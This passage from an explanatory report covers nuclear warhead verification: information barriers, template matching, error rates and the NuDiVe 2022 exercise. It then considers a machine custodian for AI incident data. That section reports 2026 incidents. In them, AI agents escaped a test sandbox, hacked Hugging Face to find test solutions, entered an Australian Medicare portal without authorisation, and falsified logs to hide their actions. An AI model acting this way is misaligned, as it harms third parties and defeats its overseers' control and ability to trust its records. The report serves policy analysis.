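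A weak source leaks less, but repeated measurements can reveal more. If the source delivers 10 per cent too few neutrons, a genuine warhead adds 1,620 bubbles instead of 1,800 and the total is 4,820. The shortfall of 180 is a tenth of the secret. Because of random variation, one such total would give an estimate of 1,800 with an error of about 700, and averaging ten would reduce the error to about 220. Such a fault is plausible, since Kowitt and colleagues used a similar type of neutron generator and their count rates varied by more than 15 per cent in one day with nothing else changed. In the Princeton method, the parties' own monitors are meant to detect such a fault.

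A small misalignment is harder to notice. If the warhead is slightly to one side of its position in the negative, the detectors show too many bubbles on one side of each internal edge and too few on the other, and this pattern traces the edge. Marleau and colleagues warn that shifts too small to detect in one inspection could become detectable after many, if inspectors keep the results.

A dummy also exposes the reference design. If the total is 5,300 and the inspector later learns that the dummy lets through enough neutrons for 2,100 bubbles, subtracting 2,100 from the total gives the preload of 3,200, which then gives the secret count of 1,800. In MIT's method, a mismatch shows the ratio between the two objects, so a dummy of known composition would reveal how much the real warhead absorbs. The Princeton researchers see this as a possible deterrent, because a host that cheats risks revealing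 its own design. But an honest host runs the same risk if a technician knocks the stand.

Glaser and Goldston propose two ways to limit the damage. In the first, the parties photograph the detectors without developing the film. The host checks the detectors in private and releases them only if they show no trace of an image. The inspector then compares them with the developed photographs to check that nobody has altered them. In the second, the host privately examines some of the detectors before the inspector may read the rest.

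Both proposals let the host withhold a result. This protects an honest host from accidents, but it weakens soundness unless the parties limit how often the host can do it. Suppose a cheating host may cancel one bad result in each round by blaming a misalignment, then try again with new preloads. Having two chances to get a lucky assignment raises its probability of surviving a round from 1/2 to 3/4, and its probability of surviving five rounds from 3 per cent to 24 per cent.

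### What the parties still have to trust

The initialisation problem remains. As Glaser said in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013), "You just need to know that one warhead is good". Custody is also harder than with an electronic template, because the reference warhead itself has to be present at every inspection and the inspector has to be sure that nobody has swapped it between inspections.

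Only the host has to trust the preloads, because the random assignment tests them for the inspector. A mistake in preparing them could reveal the host's secrets. The host also has to restrict what the inspector does with the detectors. Neutrons make materials slightly radioactive, so measuring a detector's radioactivity might reveal something about its preload. Philippe and colleagues therefore allow the inspector only to count bubbles by an agreed method. After the count, the inspector may choose some detectors to check. The parties squeeze these to remove the bubbles, then expose them again to see whether they work properly. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, went further and made a sensor material that, they say, the parties could easily authenticate without trusted electronics.

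Repetition makes digital proofs convincing, and a computer can run many rounds in seconds. Marleau and colleagues estimate that each warhead measurement, by contrast, could take from tens of minutes to hours, and they doubt that inspectors could make many more than a few tens per object. They also point out that a treaty needs evidence that can convince outsiders, which cryptographic proofs are deliberately designed not to provide. The checker in a digital proof cannot use the record to convince anyone else, because the checker could have made it up. States outside an inspection would want evidence that the host and inspector had not colluded.

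In Sandia's *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (2015), Marleau and colleagues saw a clear advantage in letting the inspector choose at the last minute. The choice gives inspectors evidence that a sealed machine does not, and it works with any type of detector.

### A Chinese scheme without a reference warhead

Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have proposed replacing the reference warhead with a neural network, a program that learns from examples to classify measurements. Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* that inspectors cannot be sure a reference warhead is genuine, that it might leak secrets, and that it can be used to verify only warheads of its own type.

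In their design, neutrons from an external source cause fission in the warhead's uranium. The neutrons that come out pass through a polyethylene plate before reaching 1,024 bubble detectors. The plate has 400 holes, and the host fills 60 per cent of them with plastic rods in a pattern it keeps secret. This scrambles the image, so the detectors no longer show the warhead's shape. The network takes the bubble counts as input and outputs whether the object has enough uranium-235, at a high enough enrichment, to sustain a chain reaction.

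The paper reports only computer simulations, although The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) made the system sound like a finished device. The simulated fakes included one warhead with uranium enriched to only 49 per cent and another missing a third of its uranium. Lyu and colleagues say the network can distinguish real warheads from fakes, but they give no error rates.

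The network also accepts loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead. Lyu and colleagues count this as a success because it suggests that the network ignores the warhead's design. But it also makes the scheme an attribute test, which avoids the need for a reference warhead by checking something weaker. A host could keep the warhead and present loose uranium instead.

It is also doubtful that the method is zero-knowledge. According to the paper, different patterns scatter the neutrons to a similar extent as long as the share of filled holes is the same, and fakes produce visibly fewer neutrons. Inspectors feed the counts into the network themselves, so they could add them up and use simulations to estimate how much uranium the object contains. The two parties are also supposed to create the training data together, but the paper does not explain how they could simulate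 a secret warhead without sharing its design.

An earlier proposal, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, would run the neural network on encrypted measurements. This protects the data during the calculation, but a detector still has to record the secret before it is encrypted.

### Whether the barrier becomes unnecessary

The Princeton group made the strongest version of the claim in the title of a paper, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston), though its abstract says that a practical demonstration was still to come. The claim is reasonable for a successful match, because the image and the negative cancel out and leave nothing secret in the bubble detectors for a computer to hide. It fails when something goes wrong, because the host then needs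 to check the data privately before the inspector sees it, and that check is an information barrier that uses procedures instead of electronics.

Sandia's CONFIDANTE, which compares two objects on opposite sides of a rotating mask, avoids the stored negative. In simplified form, if the mask lets through a share m of one object's neutrons, A, and the remaining share of the other's, B, the total is

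mA + (1 − m)B = B + m(A − B)

For identical objects the last term is zero, so the total stays the same as the mask turns. There is no preload for a fault to expose. But the total depends on how strongly the objects radiate, so the host still has a reason to hide the counts.

MIT researchers have gone back to combining the two approaches. Kowitt and colleagues put an enriched uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in front of the object, then used their analogue barrier to limit what the inspector could see. Their stated reason, which also applies to their group's earlier work, is that a full spectrum contains so much data that it is hard to prove none of it is sensitive.

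They also suggest that the inspector supply n copies of the instrument, of which the host destroys all but two. They put the chance of an undetected malicious substitution at 2/[n(n − 1)], or about 2 per cent with ten copies, which is the chance that two altered copies both survive. If the inspector alters only one, its chance of surviving is 2/n, or 20 per cent again with ten copies, and one altered instrument may be enough to leak the secret.

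The 2015 paper by Philippe and colleagues also describes a way to keep the barrier but have the host examine it last. The inspector supplies a single-use barrier inside an enclosure that blocks radio signals. The host makes the measurement while the inspector watches, and commits to the result without releasing it. The host then keeps the machine permanently and can test it for as long as it likes, even taking it apart, before telling the inspector whether the object passed. The host can't change the result during this period because it has already committed to it. But the machine could still have a hidden function that makes the result reveal something other than what the parties agreed to measure, and the host would have to find that function before releasing the result.

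## Reading a pass or a fail

Whichever method the parties choose, the measurement ends with a pass or a fail. Laboratory tests show how often a machine passes genuine objects, but the inspector needs to know how likely an object that passed is to be genuine. That also depends on how often fakes pass and how likely the object was to be genuine before the measurement.

### What a green light is worth

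Suppose an inspector already thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that an object is genuine, and the machine passes 98 per cent of genuine objects and 5 per cent of careless fakes. These numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 such objects, 900 would be genuine, and 882 of those would pass. Five of the 100 fakes would also pass. So 882 of the 887 passes, or 99.4 per cent, would come from genuine objects.

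If the host built its fakes to meet the machine's thresholds, and they also passed 98 per cent of the time, the machine would pass 98 of the 100 fakes. Genuine objects would then account for 882 of the 980 green lights, or 90 per cent. That is the same as their share before the measurement, so the inspector would have learned nothing from it.

The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is simplest in terms of odds:

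odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of genuine objects / pass rate of fakes)

The inspector starts with odds of 9 to 1. A careless fake makes the ratio 0.98/0.05, or 19.6, and raises the odds to about 176 to 1. A purpose-built fake makes the ratio 1 and leaves the odds where they were. The table shows the chance that the object is genuine after each result:

| Share of fakes that pass | After a pass | After a fail |
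|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 15.9% |
| 25% | 97.2% | 19.4% |
| 50% | 94.6% | 26.5% |
| 98% | 90% | 90% |

The value of the test depends on how often purpose-built fakes pass, which is also the hardest rate to measure. British and Norwegian engineers estimated their machine's error rates from laboratory samples that were not designed to deceive it. To measure the pass rate of purpose-built fakes, a test team would have to make fakes as good as the best a nuclear-armed state could produce. Even if all the team's fakes failed, a more skilled team's might pass.

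Sometimes the inspector can work out without an experiment how often a substitute would pass. A 600-gram piece of plutonium that meets all six Los Alamos conditions would pass about as often as a real pit. A green light is therefore better evidence about the plutonium than about the warhead. If the machine is working properly, the light still shows that the container holds more than 500 grams of weapons-grade plutonium, which the host cannot use elsewhere while it is under seal.

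A hidden switch also raises the pass rate of fakes. Suppose the inspector thinks a cheating host would have a one-in-ten chance of getting a working switch into the machine. Even careless fakes would then pass 14.5 per cent of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), and a green light would raise the inspector's confidence to 98.4 per cent instead of 99.4. Authentication matters because it lowers that one-in-ten chance.

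### Honest objects that fail

After a false fail, an honest host gets no credit for a warhead it has given up. If a machine wrongly fails 1 per cent of genuine objects and an honest host presents 500 of them, five will fail on average. The chance that all 500 pass is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. If a treaty treated every fail as a violation, an honest host would almost certainly end up in violation.

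The inspector could count the fails instead, but this would expose only large-scale cheating. If the host slipped 50 careless fakes in among the 500 objects, there would be about 52 fails on average, far too many to be chance. With five fakes, the average would be between nine and ten. An honest host would get ten or more fails about 3 per cent of the time, so a total like that would be suspicious but wouldn't prove cheating.

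The total also does not show which of the failed objects are fakes. If 99 per cent of the objects are genuine, this machine would fail about ten genuine objects and nine or ten fakes in every 1,000 tested, so only about half of the red lights would come from fakes.

### Why a fail is hard to explain

An object may fail because it is a fake. A genuine warhead may also fail because of random variation, detector drift, a container with thicker walls than usual or an unusual mix of isotopes. A physicist using an ordinary instrument would look at the spectrum to find the cause. An information barrier hides the spectrum, and many designs delete it straight after the measurement.

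An inspector who sees only a red light cannot tell whether the container holds no plutonium or lead is blocking the plutonium's gamma rays. Göttsche and Kirchner explain that lead in front of a detector leaves its own peaks in the spectrum. Strong lead peaks without plutonium peaks would fit either case, but someone who could see the spectrum would know to suspect shielding. A barrier could perhaps report heavy shielding as a separate result, though each extra result reveals a little more. In 2014 Göttsche and Kirchner knew of no research that had combined such a check with an attribute test.

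A host whose containers might cause inconclusive results is expected to declare the shielding or offer another way of measuring. An honest host has good reason to do this, but a cheating host could offer a method that its fake warhead would pass. The inspector is safer if the parties agree on the alternative before any measurement fails.

### Retests, spare machines and joint review

The obvious response to a red light is to measure again, but the retest rule affects both kinds of error. With a machine that fails 1 per cent of genuine objects and passes 5 per cent of careless fakes, three possible rules give these results:

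| Rule | Genuine objects that fail | Careless fakes that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One measurement decides | 1% | 5% |
| Retest after a fail, and accept a pass | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Best of three measurements | 0.03% | 0.7% |

A single retest nearly eliminates false fails but almost doubles the number of fakes that pass. Taking the majority result of three tests reduces both errors but requires more measurements. The parties have to fix the number of tests in advance, because repeated tests can leak the secret.

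These figures assume the errors are random and independent. If a thick container caused the first fail, it will probably cause another on a retest. A purpose-built fake that passed once will probably pass again, so retests do little to expose it.

To check whether the machine is at fault, the parties could measure an unclassified sample right after a fail, as the Americans did after measuring the pit at Los Alamos. They could also repeat the measurement on one of the jointly sealed spare machines from MacArthur's six-step procedure. If the object fails on one machine and passes on the other, something is probably wrong with one of them, but the results do not show which.

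France and Germany wrote detailed rules for handling such problems in their Nuclear Disarmament Verification (NuDiVe) exercises. They ran the exercises at the Jülich research centre in Germany in 2019 and 2022, as part of the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification. More than 20 people from 11 countries took part in the first, according to NTI. The *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* contains the rules for the second.

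Some of the rules require another measurement before anyone raises a dispute. For example, people leaving the dismantlement room walk through a portal monitor, a pair of columns with radiation detectors. If its alarm goes off, the hosts scan the person with a handheld gamma detector and then with a neutron detector. If neither finds anything, the person goes through the portal again.

There is no such retest for Sandia's template system, TRIS. If TRIS does not confirm that an object matches its template, the inspectors go straight to a dispute procedure with three stages:

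1. The two team leaders try to settle the problem on the spot.
2. If they cannot, they meet outside the controlled area with everyone involved. They may agree on extra measurements or changes to the remaining steps.
3. If they still disagree, the inspectors describe the problem in an appendix to their report, the hosts add their own comments, and a committee set up under the treaty takes up the matter.

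The procedure lets both sides continue without either having to admit fault. But it gives the committee none of the hidden data, so the committee may be no better able to explain a red light than the people who saw it.

### Evidence from outside the machine

The 90 per cent in the first example came from evidence other than the machine's result, such as where the inspectors first saw the object, whether its seals were intact and whether the host's declarations agreed with each other. If stronger evidence of this kind raised the starting figure to 99 per cent, an inspector with a worthless machine would be about as confident as one who started at 90 per cent and had a good machine.

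The same light can also mean a pass or a fail, depending on what the host has declared. Under the NuDiVe rules, a container that is supposed to hold a warhead must set off the portal monitor, and if it doesn't, a dispute follows. An empty container must not set off the alarm. The hosts keep the monitor's laptop closed whenever nuclear material is within 30 metres, so the inspectors see only the alarm lamps and must use the declaration to interpret them.

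Several weak checks can be strong together. If a seal, a camera and a portal monitor each missed 30 per cent of attempts to remove material, and they failed independently, only 2.7 per cent of attempts would get past all three. Norway and the United Kingdom likewise describe verification as a system whose parts may each be weak. They want inspectors to gather evidence until the host's declaration is the only plausible explanation for all of it. Inspectors would need a lot of background information about the site to do this, and the host may not want to give it.

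The European Leadership Network's *10 at 10* (2024), by Irmgard Niemeyer of the Jülich research centre, reports that the International Partnership similarly concluded that absolute confidence is impossible and that confidence builds up from many activities over a long time. The partnership also proposed paying more attention to methods that don't use radiation measurements or information barriers.

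But checks do not always fail independently, and in the 2022 NuDiVe exercise one bad decision weakened several of them at once.

### How the 2022 inspection failed

The exercise took place from 4 to 8 April 2022. Its fictional host, Ipindovia, had to eliminate 500 of its 1,000 warheads, and a multinational team came to verify the dismantlement of one. A weak radioactive source stood in for about 50 grams of plutonium. According to the *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*, the organisers added TRIS and other advanced equipment to make the inspection more realistic.

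Even a flawless inspection would have left some doubt about the warhead's origin. In the scenario, Ipindovia had taken the warheads off their cruise missiles with no inspectors present. When inspectors first had access to the warheads, they were already in closed containers, and a measurement confirmed only that the containers held plutonium.

On 7 April the teams checked the warhead against its TRIS template, and the hosts performed the simulated dismantlement out of the inspectors' sight. In the dismantlement room, the hosts were then supposed to fit the container of nuclear material with an electronic seal, which records any opening of its fibre-optic loop. They mistakenly thought the only laptop that could set the seal was in the equipment room, so they suggested moving the container there. A lone inspector agreed without asking the team leader.

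Nobody had searched the equipment room for radioactive material or sealed its possible exits. Camera footage showed that the unsealed container was left unattended for a time, and that a host came in, opened an equipment box and left. The same host later leaned over the container while the inspector was busy with the seal. Then a camera failed. The inspectors said it was the only one with a view of the container and was blank for about 20 minutes, while the organisers reported a failure of "a few minutes", during which one of the room's two cameras still worked. By then two inspectors were watching the container, but their colleagues would not rely on this alone, because the two might have been distracted, bribed or coerced.

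The laptop for the seal broke down, and the hosts replaced it with a spare that nobody had authenticated. The exercise's independent evaluators, led by Leesa Duckworth, pointed out that the first laptop could have put malicious code into the seal and the second might simply have confirmed it. A spare helps only if both parties have checked and guarded it as carefully as the original.

TRIS could not repair the damage, because the teams had no earlier template of the separated material to compare with the one they recorded of the sealed container. That template could show later changes, but not whether something was already missing. The evaluators also found gaps in the inspectors' custody of TRIS itself, which had nearly shaken apart during shipping and which Sandia's staff had to reassemble. They considered these gaps more serious than a possible theft from one warhead, because a doctored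 machine could let a host fake all its later disarmament.

The inspectors reported that they could not be confident that the dismantlement had taken place without diversion of material, but they did not accuse Ipindovia of cheating. The hosts insisted that nothing could have gone missing and wanted the treaty's commission to judge the incident. If they were right, an honest host failed its inspection even though no information barrier showed a red light.

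Inexperience explains part of this outcome. Four of the six inspectors had little or no background in verification, and the pandemic had prevented the teams from preparing together in person. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often trained inspectors would lose track of a container, but it shows how one unplanned move can undermine the seal, the room search and the cameras at once.

Neither this exercise nor the British–Norwegian one in 2009 tested how inspectors would deal with an unexpected fail from an information barrier. In 2009 the light was green all four times, and in 2022 the hosts listed the template confirmation among the day's completed tasks. Inspectors never had to use the dispute procedure for a red light that neither side could explain, which would be the hardest problem to resolve with it.

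## Deciding what a machine could report about AI incidents

As in a warhead inspection, the parties would need to agree on what a machine custodian of AI incident data would report. It could report whether a rival has had a serious incident, which is a threshold question like an attribute test, or whether two companies have recorded the same attack, which is a comparison like a template match. Several incidents in 2026 are good cases for testing the two designs on paper, though any account of what such a machine would have shown is conjecture because none was in use at the time.

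### What an incident record gives away

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. (An agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents escaped an isolated test environment and looked for the test's solutions on Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to some of the company's internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

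A full log of the attack would reveal several things that OpenAI might want to keep from a rival. The main model involved was an unreleased research prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, so the log records what that training achieved. It also describes previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a commercial program that supplies software packages. Anybody who learned of a flaw before the maker fixed it could exploit it elsewhere. The sequence of commands amounts to instructions for repeating the attack. The log also contains secrets that don't belong to OpenAI, such as the passwords and digital keys that give access to Hugging Face's systems.

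Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company first tried to analyse its log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data. It then used an openly available model on its own computers, and saw it as an advantage that neither the attack data nor the credentials left the company. Companies would be asked to hand over this kind of material to a machine custodian.

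Other parties usually need much less than the full log, but each needs different parts of it. Hugging Face's users needed to know to replace their access keys. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, needed an exact description of each flaw. Another AI developer would want to know how the test environment had failed, for example that agents in separate tests could leave each other messages on the server that supplied their software packages.

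### A threshold for severity

In a threshold design, each company would enter its incidents on an agreed form, and the machine would show only whether an incident was above an agreed level of severity. The parties would first have to agree on what counts as severe, and experts differ on that. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country might trigger a warning between the two governments. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

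Two other incidents show how much the choice matters. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI's agents also left about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

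| Question | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did an agent gain unauthorised access to an outside system? | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether posting on a wiki counts |
| Did it cause serious physical or economic harm? | Depends on how the parties value the clean-up | None known | None known |

A threshold based on the agent's methods reveals more about a company's models than one based on harm, which reveals fairly little. If the question is whether an agent found and used an unknown security flaw, every rival learns from a "yes" that the company has a model capable of it.

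Harm to outsiders may come long after the first warning. By 26 May, OpenAI's agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the package server, and an internal team had noticed some of this activity. On 26 June, agents in a security test took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the on-call staff traced it to the test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI now says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. A machine that reported only whether serious harm had occurred would probably have reported "no" throughout this period. One that reported whether an agent had bypassed its network controls could have reported "yes" in May, but rivals would then have learned that OpenAI's agents could do this.

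As with warheads, several answers together can also reveal more than each does alone. If the machine answers separately for each incident, a rival can count the answers. A rise from one severe incident a month to five might suggest that the company had begun testing a stronger model.

### Matching two logs

In a matching design, each party would enter a list of identifiers from its logs, such as the accounts, server names and credentials involved in an attack. The machine would report a match if two lists had enough in common, without showing either party the other's list. In July the two companies' security staff did this work themselves:

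- 9–13 July: The agents attacked Hugging Face. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. It did not know which AI model was behind it.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.
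- 19 July: A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity connected with a security test. Nobody yet linked it to Hugging Face.
- 20 July: OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Its investigators had also come across the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

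OpenAI told the public the next day. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible by asking for the cancellation of credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled.

A matching machine might have connected the incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face by 16 July, but this is conjecture and depends on what each company would have entered. OpenAI had dealt with a compromise of its package server on 5 July. If it had entered the server's name then, and Hugging Face had found and entered the same name by 16 July, the machine could have matched the entries. But if OpenAI had waited until it suspected its agents of attacking another company, it would have entered nothing before 20 July and the machine would have saved no time.

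An earlier match would not have prevented the break-in, because Hugging Face's reconstruction of it ends on 13 July. The match might have prevented a further escalation inside OpenAI on 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of part of the company's cloud systems. Somebody would still have had to act on it, and OpenAI's staff had let a test continue after the June alert. However, a link to a break-in at another company would have been a much stronger warning than that alert.

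How much a match proves depends on which items the two lists share. The agents found some of the credentials they used on the public internet, where an unrelated attacker could have found them too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI initially saw a 1 in 1,000 chance that its agents were behind the break-in. Suppose also that their attack would certainly have left a particular credential in Hugging Face's logs, and that one unrelated attack in ten would have too. A match on that credential would raise the chance to only about 1 per cent. If one unrelated attack in 1,000 would have left the name of OpenAI's server, a match on both would raise the chance to about 91 per cent, provided the two coincidences were independent.

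Even a definite match between two sets of logs does not show who was responsible. The agents broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing service, and launched part of the attack from it. That customer's logs might well have matched Hugging Face's, although the customer was another victim.

Members could also misuse the machine by entering guesses. A state that had carried out a deliberate attack could enter the identifiers of its own tools to learn whether the victim had discovered them. The parties would have to limit the number of entries and tell both sides about every match.

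A match would be fairly good evidence of a connection, because a party can't fake one without knowing what is in the other party's log. "No match" would be very weak evidence that there is none, because either party can easily prevent a match by leaving something out of its own log.

### What the owner has not noticed or entered

The Medicare case shows how long an incident can go unrecorded. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. When the model had trouble finding the information, it got into non-public parts of the Medicare statistics portal.

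Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct the events. The agent broke in on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

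| Period | Length | Reason for the delay | Could a custodian have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June – 12 August | Up to 55 days | OpenAI had not noticed | No |
| 12 August – 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI had not told the agency | Only if OpenAI had entered the incident |
| 10–15 September | 5 days | The agency had to find the email and check the claim | Partly, by alerting the right staff |

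The first two periods make up the 84 days between the break-in and the email reported in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. A matching machine would not have shortened the first period either, because Services Australia did not know about the attack and so had no attack log to enter. The agency could have entered all the portal's traffic, but the portal is a public website, so a match might have shown only that an OpenAI agent had visited it.

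Entries can also be wrong. In its email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and, according to Anews, now said that the model had accessed credentials. The company may have learned more by then. But a custodian built to report whether the agent had accessed credentials would have shown "no" on 10 September and "yes" less than three weeks later, even though it was working correctly both times.

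The owner of the records also decides how many to submit. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. This excluded the activity in May and the takeover of the package server in June, although OpenAI described both in its own report.

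Information barriers similarly cannot detect a warhead that the host never presents. But a host has to present a warhead to get credit for dismantling it, while a company that enters an incident may get only blame.

Evidence outside the owner's control can fill some of the gaps. For example, OpenAI had not publicly disclosed its agents' posts on the German wiki, but outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings in September. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day.

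### How incidents differ from warheads

A machine can check the host's declaration about a warhead against the warhead's radiation, but nothing physical ties a log to the events it describes. A digital signature does not solve this, because a company can sign an inaccurate file. VOA cites a Reuters report that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so a company might enter a false record without knowing it.

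The detail in an incident report is often also what makes it useful. A warhead inspector can do a lot with a pass or a fail, but incident responders usually need more. Services Australia received a description of how the model had got into the portal, and its staff still needed several days to confirm the weakness. With only a fail result, they would not have known where to look. JFrog likewise could not have fixed a flaw knowing only that one existed.

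Two parties could still learn from a yes-or-no answer that they need to talk, and then exchange the details themselves. Alternatively, a custodian might send each party only what concerns its own systems. Hugging Face would receive a list of its stolen credentials, JFrog would receive a description of its software's flaws, and neither would learn much about OpenAI's model. This custodian would have to release much more than an information barrier does, and the host would find it harder to be sure that none of it was secret.

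AI incidents can also develop quickly. OpenAI's agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several groups of computers in under 13 hours. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). A custodian that waited for complete, verified entries would be too slow to help stop an attack in progress, but one that accepted early guesses would often have to correct its answers.

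Warheads of the same type are similar enough that one template works for all of them. But the incidents at Hugging Face, on the Medicare portal and on the wiki have little in common beyond the company whose agents caused them. The parties would probably have to revise their thresholds as new kinds of incident appeared. Each time they applied a new threshold to an old incident, they would learn a little more about it.

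A warhead inspection usually has one host and one inspecting party, but the Hugging Face attack affected many organisations. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also used exposed credentials to access four accounts on four other services. A matching machine with ten members would have 45 pairs of logs to compare. A small membership makes it hard to keep anybody anonymous. If a custodian served three companies and reported that one of them had suffered a severe incident, the other two could identify the third by telling each other that the incident was not theirs.

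### Storing and combining secrets

An information barrier can delete its data after every measurement, but a custodian that matches incidents has to keep records of them, because two parties may discover the same attack weeks apart. It would also hold far more information than a stored template, because it would have detailed records from several rivals.

Such records are dangerous to keep. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package server's storage and used them to regain administrator access. Anyone who broke into a custodian might find similar material from every member.

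Combining records can also create secrets that no member had before. For example, one company's log might record an unfixed flaw in a security product, and another's might record that a hospital uses that product. Anyone who read both would know of a target and a way to attack it. Someone who could read all the entries could also compare the abilities of rival companies' unreleased models.

The parties could agree to delete credentials once their owners had replaced them, and descriptions of flaws once the makers had fixed them. They could also delete everything after a fixed time, but a short limit would prevent the machine from matching records entered months apart. If Services Australia had entered its June traffic and the machine had deleted it after 30 days, the machine would have had nothing to match when OpenAI recorded the incident in August.

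### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House also announced a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence".

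The announcement left out most of what the designers of a machine custodian would need to know. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were setting up the channel so that either could promptly warn the other about a serious incident, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel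 or what would happen after an alert.

As described so far, the channel is a hotline, and officials would decide what to say on it. Triolo told VOA that each government would first need a system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggested giving the work to technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. This sequence makes sense given the Medicare case, since a government cannot pass on a warning that no company has given it.

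Companies have also made proposals. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. On 16 September the company had published a framework for reporting cases in which its models misbehave, along with six reports. Tom's Hardware notes that the Medicare incident was not among them, although OpenAI had known about it since August. Under the framework, cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", apparently for security reasons, with an initial notice as soon as possible. These proposals cover who should report and when, but not how a rival could check or use a report without seeing the secrets in it.

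Triolo thought a US–China channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. A machine custodian is meant to solve that problem, at least for accidents. Melanie Sisson, also of the Brookings Institution, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. After an accident, both governments may want to find the cause, but a state that had ordered an attack would have no reason to record it truthfully.

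The political obstacles are at least as large as the technical ones. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Neither account reports a session of the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and it is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place.

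## Who would certify and authenticate a machine custodian for AI

Suppose two AI companies enter the server names and credentials from their incident logs into a machine custodian, which reports whether the lists match. In a warhead inspection, the host worries about leaks and the inspector about false answers. Here each company worries about both. That should make it easier to agree on a design, since neither company would accept a machine that didn't guard against both.

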